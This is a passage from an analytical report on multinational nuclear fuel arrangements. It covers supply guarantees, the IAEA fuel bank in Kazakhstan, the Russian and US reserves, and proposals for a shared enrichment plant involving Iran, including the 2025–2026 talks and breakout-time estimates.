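3. Encourage owners to convert existing plants into multinational ones voluntarily.
4. Build new joint plants, especially regional ones, by voluntary agreement.
5. If nuclear power keeps expanding, develop a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements, by region or by continent.

The group considered enrichment companies, a consortium of governments, and the IAEA as possible guarantors of supply. A promise from the companies would be the easiest to arrange, but somebody would have to pay for the spare capacity. It would also do little to reassure a customer that distrusted the suppliers as a group. An IAEA guarantee would have broader backing, though the group noted that the Agency's Board of Governors would have to approve it.

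The group expected states receiving a guarantee to renounce sensitive plants for at least as long as the supply contract lasted, and to accept an additional protocol. It did not settle which research such a state could continue. The line would have been hard to draw, because a laboratory that keeps improving centrifuges shortens the time its government needs to build a plant later.

### What the proposals required

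Governments, companies and international organizations put forward about a dozen proposals, most of them between 2005 and 2007. The table groups the main ones by what a state would have had to accept.

| Main requirement | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Give up enrichment and reprocessing | President George W. Bush's plan (2004); the US fuel reserve as first announced (2005); the first version of the US Global Nuclear Energy Partnership; the World Nuclear Association's supply guarantee (2006); the plan of six supplier countries (2006) |
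| Accept comprehensive safeguards and an additional protocol | Britain's guarantee of export licences (2006) |
| Accept comprehensive safeguards and have no unresolved safeguards issue | The IAEA fuel bank (proposed in 2006) |
| Belong to the IAEA and have no nuclear weapons under the NPT | The Russian fuel reserve |
| Rely on a shared plant without access to its technology | Germany's plan for an IAEA-controlled plant on extraterritorial land (2007); a Gulf states' plan for a plant in a neutral country |

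The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, proposed that if one enrichment company could not deliver because of political pressure from its government, the others would make up the shortfall in equal shares. Government stocks would be the last resort. Under Britain's proposal, a supplier government would agree in advance to let its companies export, and could stop them only if the IAEA judged that the customer had broken its non-proliferation commitments.

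Under Bush's plan, exporters would ensure that states which renounced enrichment and reprocessing could buy fuel at reasonable cost. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would refuse to sell equipment for either to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. Both non-supplier states and members of the Group opposed this ban, and the administration dropped it. The United States later removed the requirement to renounce these technologies from its Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, and the World Nuclear Association removed it from its own proposal in March 2009. According to Yudin, only the six supplier countries' plan still explicitly included the requirement by 2010.

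### The dispute over Article IV

Many states without enrichment plants thought the proposals would narrow their right to nuclear energy under Article IV of the NPT. At the treaty's 2005 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mainly developing countries, complained that exporters were already placing undue restrictions on peaceful nuclear trade. It wanted any controls to be universal and negotiated by all. Leslie Gumbi, a South African ambassador, told a UN seminar in 2009 that multilateral arrangements should not "even hint at the possibility" that states give up their rights.

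In June 2009 several members of the IAEA's board blocked ElBaradei's request to move forward with two fuel banks. Critics kept objecting even though neither bank required states to renounce enrichment. Egypt's foreign minister said in 2010 that an international bank would codify the "negative practices" of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Iran's representative at the IAEA said it would lead to "nuclear apartheid".

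The legal objection was strong against a binding rule, as the expert group had accepted. The group thought states without nuclear weapons might also want a verified ban on producing material for bombs before accepting one. The objection was much weaker against a voluntary contract, because a state can choose not to use a right without losing it. But states would have had little free choice if every major supplier had made renunciation a condition of selling fuel. Critics had reason to worry about that in 2004, when Bush proposed a coordinated policy for exporters. They had less reason to oppose the IAEA's bank on the same grounds, since its rules explicitly preserved the right to enrich.

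Their complaint about unequal treatment was harder to answer. Nearly all the proposals came from current or potential suppliers, who planned to keep their own plants. Yudin criticized these governments for drafting the proposals without consulting the intended customers.

The board approved the Russian reserve in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against. In December 2010 it approved the IAEA bank by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions. Opposition had softened less than these totals suggest, because Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the board. Pakistan did not vote, and Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained. Those four and four other states abstained in March 2011, when the board approved Britain's guarantee.

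### What governments in Asia said they wanted

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), where Yudin worked, sent a questionnaire to 14 governments in East and South-East Asia and to Taiwan. Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia, Myanmar, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand completed it, as did Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council. China sent a general statement of its position instead. Cambodia and Laos said they had no suitable office to deal with the questions, and Singapore found them too complex and politically sensitive. Malaysia, North Korea and Vietnam did not answer.

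All eight respondents thought that multilateral arrangements could reduce the threat of proliferation. All eight chose energy security as a reason states build their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, and two also chose national prestige and the wish to keep a weapons option open. The respondents then rated 18 proposals from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average scores for five of these.

| Proposal | Feasibility | Effect on proliferation | Economic benefit | Likely support |
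|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers lease fuel and take it back after use | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| The IAEA owns a fuel bank open to states in good standing under the NPT | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Suppliers give extra guarantees only to states that renounce enrichment and reprocessing | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Suppliers give extra guarantees to states that do not renounce them | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
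| All existing national plants become multinational | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The respondents preferred guarantees tied to renunciation, the condition that had caused much trouble in Vienna. This surprised Yudin, who took it as a sign that some non-supplier states might accept such a condition. Another explanation is that most respondents had no plants and perhaps did not intend to build any, so they would have given up little by renouncing them, and their neighbours would have been bound too. Japan, the only respondent with both enrichment and reprocessing plants, gave low ratings to guarantees tied to renunciation and to the conversion of national plants.

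Eight answers are too few to show what the region thought, and UNIDIR did not treat them as official positions. They also don't include one from Malaysia, which had voted against the Russian reserve. The survey is more useful as evidence of what customers found attractive. They rated a service that would remove their used fuel highest, while most governments proposing guarantees focused on supplying new fuel.

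### Building the IAEA fuel bank

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organization, started the project in September 2006 by offering $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. NTI would pay only if IAEA members contributed another $100 million in money or uranium. Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* lists their contributions: $49.54 million from the United States, about $32 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, $5 million from Norway and $400,000 from Kazakhstan. The fund of roughly $150 million was meant to buy the uranium and cover an estimated 20 years of operation, according to NucNet.

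Finding and preparing a site took most of the next decade. In 2011 Kazakhstan offered to host the bank at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the north-eastern city of Oskemen. The plant already handled uranium commercially. Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015, and the storage building opened two years later. Under the agreement, Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security, and the IAEA owns the uranium.

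Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also needed its neighbours' permission to move uranium in and out. It signed transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017. A state in a dispute with one of these countries could therefore ask the IAEA to send its fuel through the other, but delivering fuel to a state in a dispute with both would be much harder.

The first delivery, 32 cylinders from the French company Orano, arrived in October 2019 after four weeks in transit, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. That was 13 years after NTI's offer. The Kazakh company Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 cylinders. These held Kazakh uranium that a Russian plant had enriched, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*.

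The 60 cylinders contain 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. About a third of that weight is fluorine, which leaves some 61 tonnes of uranium, so Yudin gives the planned size of the bank as about 60 tonnes of LEU. That amount is enough for one complete load of fuel for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor.

#### The conditions for release

A state can ask for the uranium only when exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to a nuclear power plant and the state cannot get any from the market, another government or anywhere else. It also needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report must have found no diversion of the state's declared material, and the IAEA board must not be considering any problem with the state's safeguards. The state must promise to use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel.

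According to the IAEA, the Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria and keeps the board informed. This protects an applicant from a new political vote during a crisis. The board still has some indirect influence, because a state is ineligible while the board is considering a safeguards issue about it.

The conditions do not include an additional protocol, so a state could qualify even if the IAEA had been unable to conclude that it had no undeclared nuclear activities. Requiring one would have given more assurance against secret plants, but it would have excluded states such as Brazil and Argentina, which had refused to sign a protocol. It would also have strengthened the suspicion that the bank was a way of adding obligations to the NPT.

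The recipient pays the full cost of restocking, according to NTI. Nuclear Engineering International described slightly different terms, under which the state pays the market price at the time and the IAEA uses the money to buy replacement uranium. The distinction would matter if prices rose before the IAEA could restock, because somebody would have to pay the difference.

The IAEA's secretariat also wanted suppliers to have no right to approve later transfers of the bank's uranium. As the Arms Control Association (2015) explained, the guarantee would not be credible if the original supplier could veto a delivery that met the board's criteria.

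### The Russian and American reserves

Russia opened its reserve at Angarsk in December 2010, nine years before the IAEA bank received any uranium. The reserve is separate from the enrichment centre there. When the Director General asks for uranium, Russia has to send it with all the necessary export licences. The IAEA takes ownership of the uranium and immediately passes it to the customer. Russia also pays for storage and safeguards.

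In 2005 the United States reserved 17.4 tonnes of HEU from weapons material, enough to produce about 300 tonnes of LEU when diluted. It originally described the reserve as support for states that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Availability* (2011) set broader terms for buyers, mentioning "certain nonproliferation criteria". The department would have to confirm that the market could not solve the problem, and would then sell the fuel to an American company, which could resell it abroad.

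| | IAEA bank | Russian reserve | US reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEU | About 60 tonnes | 120 tonnes | About 300 tonnes expected in 2005 |
| Owner before release | IAEA | Russia | United States |
| Who approves a release | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General, with delivery by Russia | US Department of Energy |
| Must the customer give up enrichment? | No | No | Linked to this in 2005; the 2011 notice refers to non-proliferation criteria |

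The Russian and American reserves are larger than the IAEA bank, but a customer has to rely on the government that owns the stock. That may be acceptable when the owner did not cause the interruption. A state that Russia had cut off would have more reason to prefer the IAEA bank, since the uranium at Angarsk could leave only if Russia kept its promise. The United States keeps more formal control than Russia does. It can refuse to sell, and American law places conditions on exported fuel and gives the United States a say in whether the buyer may reprocess it.

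### A reactor that loses its supplier

Suppose a country has one 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the most common type, and no enrichment plant. The country belongs to the IAEA and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. A foreign company enriches its uranium and makes its fuel. After a diplomatic quarrel, that company's government cancels the export licence.

The country first has to look for another supplier. If Urenco or Orano can sell it LEU, the bank will not supply any, even if the new contract costs much more. The country would also struggle to qualify if its original supplier had stopped deliveries over unpaid bills, because the board meant the bank for interruptions without a commercial or technical cause. The operator probably has some time to search, since a recently refuelled reactor can run for a year or more before it needs fresh fuel.

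If every supplier refuses or has no capacity to spare, the country can apply to the Director General. The country passes the safeguards test if the latest report found no diversion and the board has no unresolved issue about it. A country under investigation fails the test, even if it has not diverted anything and its only reactor is about to run out of fuel.

The country then signs a supply agreement and pays. Making 61 tonnes of LEU takes roughly 300,000 to 400,000 SWU, assuming enrichment of 3.5 to 4.5 per cent and normal losses in the waste. At the 2026 price of about $200 per SWU, the enrichment would cost $60 million to $80 million, not including the natural uranium. The bank therefore protects a country against a refusal to sell, but not against high prices.

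Most reactors replace only part of their fuel at a time. World Nuclear News described the first 32 cylinders as enough for one such reload, so all 60 would cover slightly less than two. The bank could therefore keep a reactor that refuels every 18 months running for just under three years, which agrees with the IAEA's estimate that the stock could power a large city for three years. A new reactor would need the whole stock for its first load.

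The country still cannot use the delivered uranium until a fuel factory turns the hexafluoride into pellets, seals them in metal rods and arranges the rods in assemblies designed for its reactor. In this example, the company that has stopped deliveries also makes the assemblies. Another manufacturer might need to develop and license a replacement, which could take longer than shipping the uranium. Yudin noted this weakness in guarantees that cover only LEU. Britain's proposal could have included making the fuel, but the IAEA bank stores no finished fuel.

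The bank would also be of little use if a major supplier stopped exporting altogether. Its stock represents about 2 per cent of Russia's annual enrichment capacity in 2005. One country could use all of it, leaving nothing for the next applicant until the IAEA bought more.

### What it means that nobody has used the bank

No state appears to have drawn on the bank. Technicians tested 24 of its cylinders in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024, so all 60 were still there when tested. Vologodskaya (2026), in *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, still described a stock of 90 tonnes that January. Al Bayan gave the same figure in an article on whether Kazakhstan might hold Iran's enriched uranium. Kazakhstan had offered to do so, according to Chapple's *Project Sapphire*. This evidence does not quite prove that the stock was untouched in late 2026, but the first withdrawal would have been a major event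 for the IAEA, and there is no sign of one.

One explanation for the lack of withdrawals is that the fuel market is reliable and the bank helps to keep it that way. A government has less to gain from cutting off a customer that can get fuel elsewhere. In that case, the lack of withdrawals would be a success. The bank is also cheap insurance, since its fund comes to about $7.5 million a year when spread over 20 years.

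Evidence for the deterrent part of this argument is hard to find. A supplier considering a cut-off would worry first about losing the customer to a competitor, and that risk existed before the bank. Ukraine would not have qualified for the bank's uranium when it gave up Russian supplies, because it could buy elsewhere. No supplier is publicly known to have withdrawn a threat because of the bank, which would be good evidence of deterrence.

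The other explanation is that few states have the problem the bank was built to solve. INFCE found in 1980 that supply interruptions were rare, and the expert group thought in 2005 that the market met most needs. A state that suppliers shun for political reasons may also have a safeguards dispute, which would make it ineligible. Iran complained about foreign supply but could not use the bank while the board was considering its case.

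This second explanation fits the record better, but the bank may still reassure a country planning its first reactor, and it weakens one argument for building an enrichment plant. Similarly, Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, argued that the bank makes states that want to enrich uranium explain why they need such an expensive plant, according to Al Bayan. Anton Khlopkov, who heads a research centre in Moscow, was more cautious, saying that the bank could not guarantee restraint but gave states an incentive for it, according to Mehr News Agency's *ایجاد بانک اورانیوم توسط آژانس بین المللی انرژی اتمی*.

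The incentive is weak because a state gets the same access to the fuel bank whether or not it enriches uranium. No government is known to have abandoned an enrichment plan because of the bank. A state that wants prestige, export income or the option of a bomb would want its own plant even if its fuel supply were perfectly guaranteed.

A fuel guarantee would be more valuable if the supplier also took back used fuel, because many countries have trouble finding places to store it. South Korea told UNIDIR's researchers that expanding storage at home was a major political challenge. Russia takes back fuel from several countries that use its reactors. The expert group thought an offer to take back fuel would need an "ironclad guarantee" of removal, and doubted that many governments could persuade their voters to accept foreign waste. It expected voters to be easier to persuade if the customer gave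 up enrichment and reprocessing in return.

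## Choosing a host for a shared plant in the proposals for Iran

Foreign fuel guarantees never persuaded Iran to stop enriching uranium, so diplomats and scholars have repeatedly suggested that it share an enrichment plant with other countries. They have disagreed mainly about where the plant should be. If it were in Iran, the government could say it was exercising its right to enrich, but it could also seize the plant. It could not seize a plant abroad, but Iranian officials would see that arrangement as a way of taking enrichment away from them. The 1946 idea of spreading plants among rival powers is little help, because most of these proposals involve one plant and only one country is under suspicion.

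### Proposals from 2005 to 2026

Russia offered in 2005 and 2006 to enrich Iran's uranium on Russian soil, but Iran turned the offer down. The arrangement avoided the risk that the host would seize the plant, since Russia already had nuclear weapons and much larger enrichment plants. But Iran would again have depended on a foreign host. It still held its stake in Eurodif and had received no fuel from it.

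Iran also made offers in those years. Mousavian (2015), in *The Iran nuclear dilemma*, recalls that the negotiating team he belonged to proposed to enrich to no more than 5 per cent, export all the LEU or make it into fuel rods, and accept an additional protocol. In 2005 Hassan Rouhani, the chief negotiator, offered to share Iran's enrichment technology with other Persian Gulf states, according to Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine. Sharing it would have given the neighbours a stake in the programme but also taught them how to enrich.

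Thomson and Forden (2006), a retired British diplomat and a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* that Iran and Western governments jointly own and operate an enrichment plant in Iran. Western technicians would be on site day and night, Western accountants would monitor the business, and Western managers would take part in every operating decision. Iran would promise not to enrich anywhere else and accept extra inspections to verify this. Thomson and Forden argued that Iran could then not secretly divert uranium or use the plant for military purposes. That is plausible for diversion inside the plant, but the arrangement would not stop a government willing to expel the Western staff and divert uranium openly.

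In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment for a number of years. Researchers at Princeton University suggested using that time to turn Iran's national plant at Natanz into a multinational one, with one or more of the six powers and some of Iran's neighbours as partners, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative. All six powers had enrichment expertise, so their staff could have full access to the plant without learning anything dangerous. Access would have been harder to arrange for the neighbours, which lacked that expertise. The researchers also hoped that other Middle Eastern states would then forgo their own plants.

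The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018. In 2023 Mousavian and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel proposed a consortium for the Middle East, and in June 2025 they and two colleagues described the role each country might play, according to TribLive. In some versions, different countries would carry out different steps, so that no member could make the fuel alone. This would restrain Iran less than the Gulf states, because Iran already knew how to do every step and would have to close its own plants for the division to matter.

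#### The 2025 talks

Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, brought the idea to talks with the United States in Oman on 11 May 2025. He proposed a consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with some American involvement, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. Neither Iran nor the United States published the details.

The United States reportedly answered with a written proposal about three weeks later. Under the proposal, Iran would keep a limited enrichment programme at home and phase it out once a regional consortium existed, according to reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment*. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, opposed any agreement under which Iran gave up control of its enrichment, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran Holds Fast in Talks with U.S* (2025). The two governments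 disagreed over whether a consortium should preserve Iran's enrichment, as Iran wanted, or replace it. Israel attacked Iran in June, before they had settled the matter.

#### The American plan of March 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. An American peace plan reported in March included a consortium of Iran, the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, according to The Irish Times' *Why Trump's rehashed 15-point Iran plan will not appease Tehran*. The consortium, run by an outside manager, would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent at a site in the region but outside Iran. Iran would stop enriching at home, hand its enriched uranium to the IAEA and shut its main nuclear sites.

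| Proposal | Location | Ownership and staffing | Access to technology | Enrichment limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's offer, 2005–2006 | Russia | Russia would enrich Iran's uranium | The later Angarsk centre gives its members none | LEU |
| Thomson and Forden, 2006 | Iran | Iran and Western governments own and run the plant | Both sides work in the plant | LEU |
| Princeton researchers, 2015 | Iran (Natanz) | Iran, at least one of the six powers and some neighbours | Full access for the six powers | Reactor fuel |
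| Iran's proposal, May 2025 | Apparently Iran | Iran, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and perhaps the United States | Not made public | Not made public |
| American proposal, 2025 (reported) | The region, with limited enrichment in Iran at first | A regional consortium | Not made public | Not made public |
| American plan, March 2026 (reported) | The region, outside Iran | Five member states, with an outside manager | Not reported | 3.67 per cent |

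The March plan would put the plant outside Iran, so the United States would need to find another host. If it chose a Gulf state, a country that had never enriched uranium would have a plant on its territory. Even with black-box operation, that country could seize the machines. *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (Mintz and Sharp, 2026) criticized the American government for insisting on zero enrichment in Iran while apparently tolerating the spread of enrichment technology elsewhere.

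The plant would also have few customers. Iran and the Emirates are the only regional members with nuclear power stations, and Russia already supplies fuel for Iran's station at Bushehr. In The Washington Institute's *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, Richard Nephew, a former American envoy, and Patrick Clawson saw no clear need for a new fuel consortium and thought its main use would be to save face.

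How much a face-saving plant could achieve depends on why Iran wants to enrich. Hecker and Milani (2025), in *Time for Iran to make a no-enrichment nuclear deal*, argued that Iran needs enrichment only if it wants to keep the option of making bomb fuel. If they are right, Iran will reject any arrangement that removes the option. Iranian officials say they need a backup in case foreign suppliers fail to deliver. A plant in a neighbouring country might provide that backup, but only if Iran trusted the neighbour, which is harder during a war in which Iran has fired on the Gulf states.

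### What a seizure would involve

If the shared plant were in Iran, the government could seize it by removing the foreign staff or stopping them from coming to work. Iranian engineers could then keep the centrifuges running, or restart them if the staff had shut them down. To reach weapon grade, they would reconnect the machines or pass the same uranium through them several times. They would know how to do this with Iranian centrifuges, but with foreign machines in a black box, they would first have to work out the controls and would probably break some of the machines.

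The partners would learn of the seizure within hours, when they lost contact with their staff. They would then have to decide on a response and carry it out before Iran had enough HEU for a bomb.

The IAEA group did not specify a plant size when it estimated a few months, but the simple calculation in the table shows how much the time depends on size. It assumes that one bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's rule of thumb, in uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It also assumes that every machine works at full capacity and that the changeover takes no time. The larger plant could fuel about one 1,000-megawatt reactor, and the smaller one has a tenth of its capacity.

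| Starting material | Work needed for one bomb | Plant of 10,000 SWU a year | Plant of 100,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 5,400 SWU | About 6 months | About 3 weeks |
| Reactor fuel at 3.67 per cent | About 1,500 SWU | About 8 weeks | About 5 days |
| Uranium at 60 per cent | About 60 SWU | About 2 days | A few hours |

The work also depends on how much uranium-235 the operators leave in the waste. The table assumes 0.3 per cent for natural uranium, 0.7 per cent for reactor fuel and 20 per cent for the 60 per cent material. All the times are lower limits because they exclude the changeover, which would take a while, especially compared with the few hours or days in the last row. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build the weapon, but the other governments would probably want to act before then, because HEU is easier to hide than a centrifuge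 plant.

A shared plant large enough to supply even one power station could therefore leave them very little time. This supports Nephew and Clawson's advice that the United States should assume Iran could later seize any centrifuges on its territory, whoever controls them at first.

Supporters of a joint plant can reply that a national plant of the same size would be just as fast and would have no foreign staff to notice a diversion. To divert material from a joint plant, Iran would also have to break with several partner governments at once, including some of its neighbours. A joint plant is therefore probably safer than the same plant under Iranian control. It is still more dangerous than having no plant in Iran, which is what the United States was demanding in 2026.

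### Designing for more warning

Keeping the plant small is the most effective protection in the table, because a plant with a tenth of the capacity takes ten times as long to make enough HEU for a bomb. Such a plant could not fuel Bushehr's working reactor. But with Russian fuel already available, Iran might accept a small plant if it mainly wanted a symbol of its right to enrich.

The partners could also ship the finished fuel abroad. The larger plant would make the 840 kilograms of reactor-grade uranium needed for one bomb in about two weeks, so shipments would have to be frequent. If no fuel was left at the site, Iran would have to start from natural uranium. Making enough material for a bomb would then take three weeks instead of five days in the larger plant, and six months instead of eight weeks in the smaller one. Lowering the enrichment limit from 5 to 3.67 per cent would add only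 about a fifth to the work remaining to make that material. The limit is useful mainly because it gives inspectors a clear violation to report long before the uranium reaches 20 or 60 per cent.

These precautions would achieve less if Iran had a secret second plant. Iran Watch, an American monitoring project, calculated that Iran would have had more than 1,300 spare advanced centrifuges if it had made 10 per cent more than it installed at declared sites between February 2021 and May 2025. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and nobody outside Iran knows the real number. A hall the size of an ice hockey rink could hold about 1,500 such machines. If each did 5 SWU a year, which is also an assumption, 1,300 of them could turn seized reactor fuel into enough HEU for one bomb in about 12 weeks. Any agreement on a shared plant would therefore need inspectors to count centrifuge parts and search for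 hidden sites, as well as staff to watch the plant.

Joint staffing has a partial precedent in Iran. Under a preliminary agreement, a company owned equally by Russia and Iran was to operate the first Bushehr reactor for an initial period, according to the World Nuclear Association. Foreign staff can raise the alarm but not defend a plant, and Nephew and Clawson warned that Iran might take them hostage and use them as human shields.

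War can also drive out foreign staff without any decision by the host. On 4 April 2026, a suspected Israeli attack near Bushehr reportedly killed an Iranian guard and forced Russian personnel to leave (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). If the same thing happened at a shared enrichment plant, the partners would not know whether Iran was using their absence to enrich further.

### Kazakhstan's offer to hold the stockpile

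Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, about 440 kilograms in June 2025, would make any new plant in the country much more dangerous. Arab News' *Securing Iran's enriched uranium by force would be risky and complex* reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi thinks about 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are in tunnels near Isfahan, with more at Natanz and a smaller amount at Fordow.

In May 2026, just after meeting Kazakh President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, Grossi said that Kazakhstan was willing to take the stockpile if the United States and Iran reached an agreement, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). Kazakhstan repeated its conditional offer on 1 June, and President Trump had ruled out Russia and China as custodians, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*.

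Storing this uranium in Kazakhstan would in some ways be easier than putting a shared plant in any country. Kazakhstan already hosts the IAEA's fuel bank, and it has no plant that could enrich the uranium further. Iran and Kazakhstan both have ports on the Caspian Sea, so a shipment would not have to cross a third country. However, the fuel bank stores only LEU, and uranium enriched to 60 per cent would need much stronger protection.

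The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* therefore recommends diluting the uranium to below 5 per cent inside Iran, under IAEA supervision. Iran could then send it to the fuel bank, sell it or store it above ground under continuous monitoring. Diluting the 440 kilograms with natural uranium would produce about six tonnes of reactor-grade material, a tenth of what the bank holds now. Making a bomb from it would take about 1,200 SWU instead of 60, so other governments would have much more time to respond even if the uranium never left Iran.

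Iranian officials have been more open to diluting uranium than to exporting it. Iran International's *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says* (2026) reports that Ali Nikzad, the deputy speaker of parliament, said in April 2026 that Iran had agreed to dilute 450 kilograms inside the country through a consortium with the United States and Saudi Arabia, and that the Americans had backed out. If this one politician's account is accurate, Iran and the United States had at least considered a joint operation on Iranian soil, though for dilution rather than enrichment.

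### The talks at the start of December 2026

On 17 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum at Versailles that committed the two countries to negotiate a final deal within 60 days, according to Herrera Almela of the British research group BASIC. It soon fell apart over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route that Iran has tried to close. Most later accounts of the nuclear terms come from unnamed sources, and neither government has confirmed them:

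- In September Iran reportedly offered to dilute its 60 per cent uranium and then transfer it to a third party, according to sources who spoke to The National. In public, the Iranian president had offered only dilution and verification.
- A draft reported in October would have had Iran either send the uranium to an agreed third country or dilute it, with China as a possible guarantor, according to Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days*.
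- In November the United States reportedly agreed to let Iran enrich to 3.67 per cent on its own territory if it diluted its stockpile, as Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, noted. Weiss's account of the proposal does not mention a consortium.

Iranian officials publicly contradicted much of this. On 11 November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council again ruled out sending the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Four days later a foreign ministry spokesman denied that Iran had discussed any nuclear details, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Araghchi was more flexible. He said Iran would negotiate over the stockpile but not export it, and that a fair formula on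 enrichment was possible as part of a wider agreement. An unnamed source said the United States still wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that American envoys met Qatari mediators in November, but that the contacts had brought no significant progress. On 1 December a Qatari official said efforts to revive the negotiations were continuing, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). If the November report is correct, the United States had become willing to accept a small national enrichment programme in Iran, which would leave a shared plant with little purpose in these talks.

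## Why most proposals failed and a few survived

The shared plants proposed for Iran belong to a long line of schemes, most of which failed. To judge a new proposal before trying it, a government has to decide what would count as success. A scheme can succeed in being set up, in lasting, and in restraining the spread of the ability to make bombs. The table scores the main cases on each measure and, for comparison, includes the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports and shares nothing.

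| Case | Came into being | Lasted | Restrained the spread of bomb-making capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No | – | No |
| Atoms for Peace pool | Barely | The IAEA did, the pool did not | Mixed: it made inspection normal but spread reactors and training |
| Regional centres, plutonium storage and the Committee on Assurances of Supply | No | – | No direct effect |
| Eurochemic | Yes | Reprocessed for less than ten years | No, it taught its members to reprocess |
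| Urenco | Yes | Yes | Partly: German enrichment came under joint control, but designs leaked |
| Eurodif | Yes | Yes, for decades | Perhaps a little: partners got fuel without the technology |
| Angarsk centre | Yes | Yes, with four members | Possibly in Ukraine, which had considered enriching |
| IAEA fuel bank | Yes | Yes, apparently unused | No known case |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes | Yes | Probably |

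The IAEA's expert group called Urenco and Eurodif successes, but wrote in the same summary that past initiatives had produced no tangible results. Both statements can be true if "initiatives" means plans that diplomats drew up for other countries to join, since the governments that started Urenco and Eurodif wanted enriched uranium for themselves.

### The competing explanations

The IAEA's group mainly blamed the failures of the 1970s and 1980s on disagreement over the conditions for taking part, and Rauf gives the same reason. The history of the fuel bank supports this explanation. The bank's sponsors first described it as a service for countries without enrichment plants, but dropped that restriction after criticism from the Non-Aligned Movement, according to *The Contribution of Multilateral Nuclear Approaches to the Sustainability of Nuclear Energy* (2012), a University of Tokyo review.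 No member of the IAEA's board voted against the bank in 2010. But blaming disagreement over conditions comes close to restating that the proposals failed, without explaining why governments could not agree.

Distrust is one reason most proposals failed. Lawrence Scheinman, who advised the expert group, wrote for the Arms Control Association that Cold War tensions made agreement impossible in 1946. For later proposals, he put more weight on unequal treatment and argued that any new limits would have to apply to every state, including those with nuclear weapons. The Tokyo review traces this problem to the NPT. In 1946 the United States had wanted to take dangerous activities away from all nations, but the treaty gave every member an equal right to peaceful nuclear energy, so any later limit on enrichment looked like the loss of a right.

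Other explanations are economic. The expert group thought that talks lost momentum when reactor building slowed, and that the market already met most countries' need for fuel. It also cited a 1997 IAEA symposium, which concluded that governments had cared about political legitimacy and public support, while companies had cared about whether a plant would work and make money.

Technology may also have spread too early. The Tokyo review notes that Western European countries and Japan were already developing their own sensitive plants when the United States proposed limits in the 1970s, and did not want interference. According to the expert group, smaller, cheaper plants have since made national independence more affordable, though large plants still cost less per unit of output.

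| Explanation | Who offers it | Cases it fits | Cases it does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement on conditions | IAEA group, Rauf | Plutonium storage, Committee on Assurances of Supply | Eurochemic, which closed after its members had agreed |
| Distrust between rivals | Scheinman | Baruch Plan, Iran | Quarrels among allies over plutonium in the 1970s |
| Sovereignty and unequal treatment | Scheinman, Tokyo review | Fuel guarantees tied to giving up enrichment | Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is unequal and survived |
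| Weak demand | IAEA group | Regional centres | Baruch Plan; Urenco, which survived the slowdown |
| A fuel market that worked | IAEA group, Yudin | Atoms for Peace pool, little use of guarantees | Baruch Plan; plutonium storage |
| Governments and industry wanted different things | 1997 symposium | Regional centres | Baruch Plan, which came before a civilian industry |
| Technology spread first | Tokyo review | American proposals of the 1970s, Iran | Urenco, whose partners all had centrifuges already |

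### Testing them against the cases

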